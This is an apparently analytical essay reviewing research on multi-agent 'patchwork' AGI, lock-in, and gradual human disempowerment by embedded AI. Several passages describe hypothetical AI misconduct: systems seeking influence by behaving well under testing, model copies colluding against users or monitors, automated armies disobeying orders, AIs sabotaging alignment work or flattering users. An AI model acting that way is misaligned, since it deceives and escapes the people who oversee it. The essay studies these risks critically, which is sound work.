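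The agents might work together like the staff of a company, with shared plans, or like traders in a financial market, where each follows its own incentives and prices coordinate their actions. People could be part of the patchwork too. If agents set the objectives and hired humans for narrow or physical tasks, the system would still count as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. The general ability could build up slowly as agents gained skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduced better software for dividing up the work. Either way, people might not recognise it immediately.

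Genewein and colleagues start from a later point, assuming that individual agents have already reached human level, and ask how a group of them could become superintelligent. Forming such a group is one of their four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger scale, new methods and recursive self-improvement, and several routes could operate at once. They also argue that the group might be highly centralised, because an AI chief executive could talk directly to all 50,000 employees of a company, while a human one needs layers of managers to reach that many people.

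Evans and colleagues argue that intelligence is social, and that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways for minds to work together, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and language let knowledge accumulate over generations. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the whole economy, so in practice the system was more intelligent than he was.

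They report something similar inside reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce internal debates in which different perspectives question and correct each other. The researchers amplified these debates and showed that they help explain why the models do well on hard problems. Models also became more conversational even when they were rewarded only for accuracy.

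But these debates take place inside one model, which one company can own and switch off. Evans and colleagues' remarks about institutions are more relevant to the question of power. A courtroom functions because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. A judge's power comes with the role, so an AI that took over a comparable role would gain power that depended little on its intelligence.

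The agreement among these writers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their work is connected. Matija Franklin co-wrote both DeepMind papers, Evans and his co-authors are on another research team at Google, and Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a precedent.

### Dividing the work

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the patchwork with the example of a financial report. Agent A receives the request and divides it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue, net income and other figures from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in them. Agent A then combines the results into a summary that none of the four could have produced alone.

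Drexler expects this kind of specialisation because fields such as organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another, so learning them together brings few benefits. A single system that handled all three would probably have to reproduce the same divisions internally. He cites a translation system in which one component sent fragments of sentences to a few of its thousands of small networks. During training, these networks came to specialise in different aspects of meaning and grammar, although nobody had assigned them those specialisms.

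However, that specialisation happened within one system, as did the debates in reasoning models. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, because the "specialists" are a general model given different instructions. Much of the gain comes from running many copies at once.

Agents A to D could easily be four copies of one model, with Agent B having access to a search engine and Agent D having permission to run code. The division of labour would then be mostly a division of tools and permissions. This weakens the claim that general ability needs many different minds, but it supports the view that an agent's power depends on its place in a system. For example, Agent B would become much more powerful if it had access to a company's bank account, even though it would be no more intelligent.

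### What a cheaper model saves

The economic case for many agents is that the best model costs too much for most tasks. Fortune (2026) quoted Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, as saying that companies don't really need the biggest, highest-end model for a problem. Amazon has an interest in this view because it sells computing to customers who run cheaper models.

To see how much a cheaper model could save, suppose that the best model gets 85% of a company's tasks right and a cheap one gets 65% right at a tenth of the cost. Let an attempt by the best model cost 1 and an attempt by the cheap model 0.1. The company could try the cheap model first and pass only its failures on to the best one. If it can detect failures for free, the average cost per task is

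0.1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.45

That costs less than half as much as using the best model for everything. The company still gets 85 out of 100 tasks right if the best model can do every task the cheap one can, and more if the two models tend to fail on different tasks.

Free detection is realistic for some programming, where automatic tests show at once whether the code works, but much less so for a legal opinion. If an imperfect check misses a fifth of the cheap model's failures and wrongly rejects a tenth of its good work, the bill hardly changes, but more errors get through.

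| Method | Average cost per task | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 0.10 | 65 |
| Cheap model first, free and perfect check | 0.45 | 85 |
| Cheap model first, free but imperfect check | 0.45 | 81 |
| Best model only | 1.00 | 85 |

Checks also cost money. If the company would otherwise have used the best model without checking its work, a check has to cost less than 0.55 to be worthwhile. With the best model at $1 a task and a reviewer who costs $60 an hour, that pays for 33 seconds of attention. A company that would have checked the best model's work anyway has more room. With k as the cost of a check, trying the cheap model first costs less as long as

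0.1 + k + 0.35 × (1 + k) < 1 + k

which holds until k reaches about 1.57, or 94 seconds of the reviewer's time.

The cheap model saves 90% of the best model's price per attempt but makes 20 more mistakes in every hundred tasks. If nobody checks the results, it is the better buy only if a mistake costs less than 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times that price. At $1 an attempt, the threshold is $4.50, and a wrongly refused benefit or a missed tumour costs far more.

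The cost argument holds for work that is routine or easy to check. Where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot, the same argument favours the most reliable models, and there may be only two or three of those. Cheap models could make dependence on AI widespread while the most consequential decisions still went to a few companies' models.

Open weights also change who benefits from the dependence. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* summarises a 2026 letter in which large technology companies argue that open models let hospitals and factories run specialised AI locally, and that closed models create concentrated points of failure. A hospital with its own copy of an open model doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw it. But the hospital still needs computers to run the model, and if it rents them from a cloud company, it depends on that company's data centre instead of the developer.

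### Agents that hire each other

Specialists are useful only if their customers can find them and exchange work with them. Two technical standards now make this easier. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, gives AI systems a common way to connect to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different developers describe their skills and pass tasks to each other. Connecting 100 agents to 100 tools could take 10,000 separate pieces of software without a standard, but only 200 with one, because each agent and each tool needs a single connection.

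The next step is for agents to pay one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine a robot that asks another robot to do a job nearby and offers to pay for its time and energy. The second robot isn't sure whether the price is fair, so it pays an online agent with a wider view of the market for advice. People would see only that the job got done. In another example, two AI assistants bid for the same holiday accommodation, and the one that gives way receives compensation to spend on its owner's more important requests.

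The cost of connecting agents largely determines how quickly such a network grows. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues predict that a high cost would keep the network sparse and delay general ability. If standards reduce the cost almost to nothing, they think "hyper-adoption" could follow and outpace the development of safeguards.

Markets of this kind can have large effects that nobody chose. During the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to each other and American share prices collapsed within minutes. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a crisis among AI agents could spread to the human economy in the same way. Many people's decisions determine how closely the AI and human economies mix, and no single actor controls the outcome. A company that kept its own agents out of the market would still be exposed through its banks and suppliers.

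### How a preference turns into lock-in

Users may stay with a system they no longer want because replacing it has become too expensive. Suppose a government office would gain $1 million a year by replacing its AI system, and plans three years ahead. It will switch if the change costs less than $3 million. In the first month, switching costs little more than a new subscription. Three years later, the office has redesigned its forms around the system, built other software on top of it, and moved or dismissed the staff who used to do the work by hand. Switching now costs $5 million, so the office keeps the system even though it would still gain $1 million a year from the alternative.

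The gap also measures the supplier's power. The office loses $3 million by staying and would lose $5 million by leaving, so the supplier could impose almost $2 million more in higher prices or unwelcome conditions without driving the office away.

Reorganisation is expensive, so an organisation that has been through it once is reluctant to do it again. Tomašev and colleagues refer to the "productivity J-curve" that economists associate with electricity and computers. Companies that adopt such a technology first spend heavily on new procedures and equipment, and their measured productivity falls before it rises.

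Skills are probably harder to replace than software. An office can buy a new program in a week, but it takes years to train an experienced caseworker, and the people who could do the training may have left. Going back to human work therefore keeps getting harder after the software is complete, even if the supplier does nothing.

The strongest evidence against lock-in is that customers may be able to change suppliers easily. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect AI work of today's standard to become a commodity that customers could buy from many interchangeable suppliers. Common standards would help, because an office could disconnect one model and connect another.

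Competition and shared standards make it easier to change suppliers, but not to stop using AI. Competition lowers prices, which attracts more users, who then rebuild their procedures around AI and lose the skills they used to have. Standards add to the pressure, since customers' agents may be unable to deal with a company that has no agents. A society with dozens of competing suppliers, none of them with much power, could still be unable to manage without AI, and this lock-in would limit everyone's choices.

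Laws may also come too late to prevent it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite a survey of AI governance that found regulators focused mostly on the late stages, when systems are already in use. By then, design choices have had system-wide effects that are difficult to reverse.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that AI's influence depends on how people adopt it, but they reject the idea that AI will be a power in its own right. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" even though both transformed societies. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) reproduced, they criticize the tendency of both optimists and pessimists to treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

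They argue that several stages separate an invention from its effects. Narayanan describes these stages in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers develop a method, such as a large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps, and eventually people and organisations adapt to what has become possible. Tests of a model measure only the first stage, so they don't show whether a product built on the model is useful. Aalborg University, which teaches the essay in a course on AI policy, summarises its conclusion as gradual change over decades, with existing institutions able to keep humans in control.

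In their September 2025 companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their thesis without retreating from it. Many readers had become interested in it after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5, and the two warned them against changing their minds about the direction of AI because of one product update. By the same standard, one impressive model wouldn't refute the thesis. Evidence about how quickly organisations adopt AI and reorganise around it would be a better test.

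Narayanan and Kapoor's stages describe well how embedding happens, and give a reason to doubt it will happen everywhere within a year or two. They are less convincing as a reason to expect that people will keep control. Electricity is a normal technology, and no modern state could switch it off. Governments control it because they can regulate the companies that generate it, and because power stations don't make decisions. An AI that approves loans or assigns hospital beds does make decisions, even if it has no ambitions. Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt, but they might also become more dependent on AI during that time.

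The expected pace also depends on who does the reorganising. Past technologies took effect slowly because people had to redesign factories and offices first. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI to avoid such delays by replacing whole processes and bypassing inflexible organisations. A bank that takes ten years to adapt might lose its customers to one that designed its work around AI from the start. Heavily regulated services such as hospitals and courts are harder to bypass, so Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades seems more plausible for them.

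In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler gives his own reason for expecting people to remain in charge. He separates tactical decisions, where speed often matters, from strategic ones, where quality matters more. An AI that could make excellent strategic decisions could also suggest excellent options, so senior leaders can get most of the benefit while keeping their authority, which he thinks they will want to do. He is probably right about what leaders want, but a minister who receives every option and every criticism of it from the same system has less authority than their formal power to decide suggests.

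### Generalists, copies and coordinators

A cheap enough general model would remove most of the reason to use specialised ones. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen even faster than the underlying cost of computing, by a factor of 13 a year on average in one estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. At that rate, a price would fall by nine-tenths, the difference between the two models in the cost example, in about 11 months. If prices fell fourfold a year, it would take about 20 months. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialised models may still be slightly cheaper, though a slight saving may not justify building and maintaining them.

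The paper's account of uneven abilities is also out of date. It said that most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The evaluation organisation METR has found that the length of the tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly, so individual models may become generally capable before any patchwork of models does.

This objection seriously weakens the patchwork hypothesis but barely affects the argument about dependence. A hospital that uses twelve specialised systems can lose one and carry on with the others. If it replaces all twelve with one general model, losing that model would disrupt all the work the twelve did. If general models succeed, power would still come from embedding, but fewer companies would hold it.

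Another objection is that thousands of agents may not be independent of each other. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes and respond to events in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues mention copies as an advantage, because agents with the same training should have fewer conflicting aims. That helps a company whose agents are trustworthy, but if the shared model has a bad goal, it also makes it easier for the copies to act together against their users.

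Drexler answers that people can give AIs opposing roles, as competitors, critics and monitors, so that a conspiracy would have to include systems built to expose it. This works best if the systems differ. Suppose each reviewer misses one error in ten. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent would all miss only one error in a thousand. Three copies that miss the same errors would miss one in ten, as many as one reviewer would. If the copies shared half of their misses, about one error in twenty would get past all three, fifty times as many as with independent reviewers.

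Drexler's own work gives a reason to expect AI systems to be similar. Self-driving cars learn together because a thousand cars that pool their experience can collect a given amount in a thousandth of the time, and the developer can spread the cost of training over all of them. As a result, every car in the fleet drives alike. Companies that want diverse reviewers will have to give up some of these savings.

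Power can concentrate in the coordinator even when there are many agents, which is the hardest objection for anyone who finds a world of many agents reassuring. In the financial-report example, Agent A chooses which agents get work, sees all their results and writes the version the customer reads. A can hire another search agent if Agent B disappears or charges too much, but there is no report without A. Ability is spread among four agents, but most of the power belongs to A, or to whoever runs it. Tomašev and colleagues expect progress to look increasingly like the development of such coordinating software.

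Suppose one company's coordinator handled most of the paid work in an economy. The company could decide whose agents found customers and take a share of every transaction. That would be close to the control over taxation that Bostrom expects a singleton to have. The company would still lack a singleton's protection against threats, because a government could regulate it or break it up, as long as the government's own agencies could keep working in the meantime.

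One coordinator won't necessarily dominate, because anyone can build software that follows a public standard. Tomašev and colleagues think that agents might eventually find and hire each other through directories, without a central coordinator. Much depends on how easily customers can switch coordinators. A coordinator that has spent years recording which agents do good work for a particular ministry would be hard to replace, even if its competitors could hire all the same agents.

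## How embedded AI could disempower people without a takeover

Modern societies can't do without electricity, but few people think of that as a catastrophe. Power companies also depend on people, since they need paying customers and engineers. Dependence on AI might not be mutual. People could go on needing banks, ministries and armies that run on AI, while those institutions needed fewer and fewer people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence in this way, even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI ever tried to seize power. The paper counts that as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's potential.

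### The six claims

Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't function without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
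4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it easier to lose influence over the others. A company can turn money into favourable laws, for example, and the laws into more money.
6. If people lose influence over all of them, they may end up unable to command resources or even to keep themselves alive.

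The second claim is the most original. Anyone with a little money can buy coffee in a rich country because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living. Customers have money to spend because somebody wants their work too. Nobody designed this arrangement to serve coffee drinkers, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people overlook its importance because they have never seen a society without it.

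Competition is their main reason for expecting institutions to replace people. A company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and AI can work around the clock and costs little to copy. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for human staff, but not for AI. Fewer people may train for a job before AI can do it. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them will study it, and employers who can't find translators will then have to automate the work.

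### Wages, spending and votes

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed stable for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show that today's economy consists mostly of people making things for other people.

The effect of a lower labour share is easier to see in a simplified economy that produces 100 a year. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it. The owners of companies, land and machines earn 40, spend 10 and invest 30. Workers therefore account for 60 of the 70 in consumer spending, or 86 per cent, which means few companies can ignore what workers want.

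Suppose AI then takes over most work and labour's share of income falls to 10 out of 100. If owners still spend a quarter of their income, they spend 22.5 and invest 67.5. Consumer spending falls to 32.5, of which workers account for 31 per cent. Most of the economy now produces whatever investors order, such as data centres.

The state could prevent this by taking 50 from the owners and paying it to the workers. Workers would then have as much to spend as before, but most of it would come from the state.

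| | Today | Labour share of 10, no redistribution | Labour share of 10, with redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' wages | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Payments from the state to workers | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Consumer spending | 70 | 32.5 | 70 |
| Workers' share of consumer spending | 86% | 31% | 86% |
| Share of workers' income that comes from the state | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Redistribution fully restores workers' influence as consumers in this example, but it does much less for their influence as voters. A flat tax on what people and companies earn would collect 60 per cent of its revenue from wages today and only 10 per cent after automation. A general strike would then hardly reduce tax revenue, while a government that stopped its payments could ruin most households within a month. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who rely on the state to fix the economy then need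 the state to keep acting in their interest. They would have little besides their votes to make it do so.

The example exaggerates the division between workers and owners, since many workers own shares through their pensions. It also leaves out growth. If the economy became ten times as large, workers with a tenth of it would earn 100 instead of 60, even without redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but have less say in what happens. Absolute disempowerment means they can't meet their basic needs. If competition from AI companies for land and energy made housing, food and heating five times as expensive, a household that used to spend 30 on them would need 150, and an income of 100 would no longer be enough.

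Rising wages would be weak evidence that people are safe from disempowerment. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow for a time as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them.

### States and cultures that need fewer people

Governments need citizens for more than taxes. They extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did these jobs, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk. It might also detect protest movements before they grew large enough to matter.

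Oil states provide some evidence for this. Political scientists call countries "rentier states" if they live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the needs that helped create them. Unlike a fully automated state, however, Norway still relies on its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

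People's influence over law could fade even if every legal procedure stayed in place. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Citizens might then need AI to understand the new laws. Officials today can make an exception for someone a rule was never meant to cover. Kulveit and colleagues count this discretion among the things that keep governments responsive to human needs.

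Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas have always needed people to pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to lose the people who could spread it. AI could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts became training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, can adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread mostly through people, so this is only weak evidence that machines could sustain a culture by themselves.

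### Four ways to lose control

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a similar loss with a different cause. It distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and is usually caused by one superintelligence that reaches every important system and meets nothing that can slow it down. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each cause limited harm in their own part of society. These harms interact and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

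Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, deepfakes have made it hard to know what to believe, and hackers have millions of entry points through household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments struggle to organise a joint response because each has a crisis at home. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

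Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers this objection by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, which supports the objection as much as the reply. The scenario explains well how a disaster could become much worse than its immediate cause, but it gives less reason to think that the survivors could never rebuild.

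Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Police can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. An AI that learned by trial and error to lower the number might do either. Companies could learn to raise profits by manipulating customers, and investors could get richer on paper while their advisers misled them about what their money achieved. People would correct these measures for a while, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated to work out unaided. AI would then make the corrections, and people would judge them by another imperfect measure.

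The second half of the post is closer to a takeover. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, because such systems would have good reason to behave well during testing. They would make themselves useful until society could no longer survive many of them failing together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. He thinks a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might trigger it. It could also happen quietly, with an automated army failing to carry out its generals' orders.

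A commenter on Christiano's post objected that it misled readers into imagining a future without robot armies, when people would ultimately lose to military force they couldn't overcome. Another described AI-run companies merging until one AI controlled a country's whole economy and turned against humanity. Christiano agreed that such mergers could make his scenarios worse. They would also replace many embedded systems with a single dominant agent.

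Andrew Critch focuses on processes that continue no matter who carries them out. His example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that one friend's.

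In Critch's main story, companies buy software that gives management advice and soon let it make the decisions, while companies that hold back fall behind. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction and energy begin to trade with each other so fast that human banks can't keep up. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Goods become very cheap, so regulators who judge a company by its effect on consumers have no grounds to act against it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are harming humanity, people depend on them for basic needs. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

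Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate in time to keep up. The ending stays the same, because competition rewards whichever company removes a human delay next. In the last version, some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would mean civil war with the companies and everyone who relies on them. Christiano expects a similar problem. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees, who could stop anyone trying to reverse it, and most of whom would want to.

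| Scenario | Main cause | Must AIs seek power? | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | No | The economy keeps running, but people lose their influence and perhaps their livelihoods |
| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms weaken society | No | A shock brings down the systems people rely on |
| Christiano, first half | AI pursues what people can measure | No | Reported results look good while people lose control |
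| Christiano, second half | Training favours AIs that seek influence | Yes | Many automated systems fail or disobey together |
| Critch | Competition to produce faster | No | Companies use up what people need to survive |

Different measures would help in different scenarios. Backup power stations and paper records would be very useful in Kasirzadeh's scenario but would do little in Kulveit and colleagues', where the economy never breaks down. In Christiano's scenario, developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users intend, so solving that problem would prevent most of the harm. Critch thinks solving it would help in his scenario but not be enough, because society would also have to reduce the competition.

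Critch's story doesn't fully establish this. It describes the companies' real goals as opaque products of their training, so their AI was never entirely faithful to its owners. A faithful AI could run an equally efficient company and still spend the profits on what the shareholders wanted, including food. The story would work with faithful AI if every board asked its AI chief executive for a monthly meeting, then cancelled the meetings because a rival had cancelled its own. Each AI would do as its board asked, and all the boards would lose track of their companies. No board would want this outcome, but none could prevent it alone.

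### When a few people keep the power

Disempowerment need not affect everyone. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) retells an episode of an animated series in which a superintelligent yogurt gains control of the United States. Carvalho suggests that the yogurt represents the human elite that AI could create, though most viewers would take it to represent AI itself.

In Carvalho's account, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they need growth and fear foreign rivals. The companies use this advantage to buy up energy, logistics and other industries, and security agencies become their partners. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, could then bring another country to a standstill or ruin a competitor by denying it access to AI. That power would come from their position as suppliers of AI, and it depends on how hard it is for others to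 build comparable systems.

Cheap and widely available AI would remove much of that danger but leave another. Throughout history, the rich have needed other people to work in their factories and fight in their armies. Carvalho argues that once AI and robots could do both, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. If Carvalho is right, the owners in the earlier example would have both the motive and the means to stop the state from taking 50 from them to restore workers' spending.

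People might also become less capable. If they expected to lose to AI, they would invest less in learning skills and have fewer successful people to learn from, which would make it easier for AI to outperform them. Carvalho thinks GDP could even shrink, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect growth that might hide people's loss of influence. Carvalho presents his whole scenario as an unlikely extreme. Its weakest part is the assumption that elites share one interest. Companies that sell to ordinary consumers would lose their customers if incomes collapsed, so they might support redistribution.

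A small group could also use AI to seize power outright. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson expects such coups to concentrate power more extremely than the gradual route would, and finds them more worrying. The gradual route doesn't require anyone to break the law or even want more power, because elites only have to let markets and competition continue without intervening.

Gradual disempowerment through embedded AI could make a coup easier. Plotters usually need thousands of soldiers and officials to obey them, or at least not to resist. An army that replaced most of its soldiers with machines to save money would also remove most of the people who could refuse an illegal order.

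### Resistance and reversal

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for leaving out most of what people do when technology threatens them. In both scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse. People lose their jobs, then their political influence, then their ability to object, and hardly anyone resists.

Past protests against new technology give good reason to expect a backlash against AI. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the next protesters may be more effective because many of them will be highly skilled professionals, who are better able to organise.

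People also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of powerful AI might lead to laws, strikes or violence that prevent it from being built. Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development a "social singularity". He also doubts that disempowerment would be as global as Kulveit and colleagues suppose, because countries would respond differently. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI it dislikes.

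The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries on the way to collapse and says researchers still need to find out when corrective feedback stops being enough. Kulveit and colleagues argue that attempts to use the state to control the market and culture may backfire. Christiano expects populist movements and countries that "really put on the brakes", but he thinks those countries would fall behind.

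The scenarios do include resistance, but its failure is mostly an assumption. A later paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), simulates three processes that reinforce each other and finds that ordinary reforms only delay the loss of human control. It has the same weakness, because a model built from reinforcing processes was almost certain to produce that result.

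Whether cautious countries fall too far behind depends on how much their caution slows growth. If two countries start with equal economies and the cautious one grows at 5 per cent a year while its rival grows at 7, the rival's economy is 46 per cent larger after twenty years. Many countries live safely beside neighbours whose economies are larger than theirs by much more than that. If the rival grows at 15 per cent, its economy is six times as large after twenty years, and the cautious country may have to change course or find a protector.

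Jedlička's historical cases show that resistance is likely, but not that it succeeds. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so organised workers are most powerful before AI can replace them. Some people will also defend AI because their jobs depend on it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" opposed by people who have lost work or freedom, and accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Governments can act too, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it moved to remove Anthropic's Claude from its systems.

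### Honest advisers and human owners

Davidson's objections go further, because they apply even if nobody resists. Suppose developers have learned to build AI that tells its users the truth and does what they want. People would no longer earn wages, but they would still own the companies, the land and the AI, so all income would go to human owners if AIs earned nothing. If AIs did earn wages, competition among many copies might push those wages down to the cost of running a computer, and governments could tax anything above that. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author David Duvenaud, also questioned how humanity as a whole could lose its income if people own every AI and receive all the profit.

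Human ownership of most wealth would at least delay disempowerment. In one example, people start with 99 per cent of all wealth, and AIs that can legally own property have the other 1 per cent. If human wealth grows at 5 per cent a year and AI wealth at 8 per cent, the AIs will take about 163 years to catch up, and a modest tax could stop them. Davidson also points out that competition gives nobody a reason to let AIs keep property, since an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits.

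Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a counterexample. It began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people who could own factories and later stand for Parliament, so the case shows that one group of owners can lose to another, not that owners as a class can lose to their property. Christiano's misled investors are a better example. Someone who owns shares in a thousand companies and can't tell what any of them does has wealth but little control.

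Honest AI would help those investors and could also help politicians. Davidson finds it hard to imagine how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies could all lose their power if each had a superintelligent adviser that warned them. They are few enough to negotiate with each other, and they would have a strong reason to do so.

Duvenaud replies to this kind of argument that competition can produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is faithful. A simple game shows when he would be right. Two companies each earn 10 a year if both keep human managers in charge of important decisions. If one secretly hands those decisions to AI, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both do, they earn 8 each. Considering only a single year, an honest adviser would have to tell each company that it would earn more by handing over the decisions, whatever the other did.

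Two companies that compete over many years could agree not to hand their decisions to AI, each threatening to do so for good if the other cheated. Suppose each values next year's profit at 80 per cent of this year's. Keeping the pact is then worth 50 in total. Cheating is worth 46 if the other company finds out after one year, and 50.8 if it takes two, so the pact holds only if cheating is caught quickly. AI could help by checking what each company was doing. A pact would be much harder to keep among thousands of companies, most of which could gain by cheating a little.

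AI advisers can also be honest and still fail to help. Most AI will probably work for organisations, whose interests may differ from those of the people affected. A minister who asks how to win the next election will get advice on that rather than on longer-term problems. A person who doesn't want to hear bad news can choose an AI that avoids the subject.

Davidson's scenario is the most persuasive version of the disempowerment argument. In it, about 20 companies develop leading AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The AIs aren't trying to seize power, but they sometimes spend resources on their own aims, and people who tolerate this get richer than people who don't. The tolerant people adopt beliefs that excuse it, such as the idea that AIs deserve a share of the future, and prefer assistants that play down the risks. Careful people use AI less and start fewer companies, so they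 control a smaller share of the economy each year. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected.

The story needs AI to stay slightly unfaithful for a long time. Davidson doubits this would last, because millions of fast AI researchers would be working on the problem. If these AIs were faithful enough to make progress, each generation would be more faithful than the last. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. But Davidson accepts that developers might know how to build truthful AI and still not build it, because customers preferred more flattering AI.

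People also disagree about whether handing over decisions would be bad at all. Davidson thinks a trustworthy AI could govern much better than selfish and often incompetent people, and refusing to let it could be a serious mistake. Kulveit and colleagues think losing the ability to direct the future would be a great loss even if life remained comfortable. People who agree on every fact could still disagree about this. A handover that voters could reverse would give both sides much of what they want, but voters would have to keep enough power to take the decisions back.

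### How much of the argument survives

The claim that institutions serve people because they need their work is partly right. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because their working children would object to seeing them starve. If nobody's work were needed, people would have only their votes to make institutions serve them. The third claim is therefore sound if it means that people would lose bargaining power, but it doesn't follow that institutions would immediately stop serving them.

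The fifth claim is true in both directions, since companies can turn wealth into political influence and voters can use political influence to take wealth from companies. Nobody has measured which effect would be stronger in an automated economy, so Kulveit and colleagues have described a danger without showing that it is the likely result.

The argument's last step, that everyone is disempowered, is its weakest. It requires the people who own and command the AI to lose control too, and the most convincing explanations for that involve AI that misleads them or has its own aims. Davidson guesses that universal disempowerment despite faithful AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by unfaithful AI. This is one person's rough estimate, but it is well reasoned. Most people could still lose nearly all their influence to a few owners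 and officials, which is the part of the argument that best withstands the objections.

Davidson hopes that people can deal with these problems as they appear, because a gradual process gives them time to understand it and better AI to help. The government office that got locked in to its AI system also had time, but it waited until switching cost more than it was worth. A country that waits for clear evidence of disempowerment may by then have dismissed the officials, soldiers and workers it would need to reverse it.

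## What experiments with AI agents show

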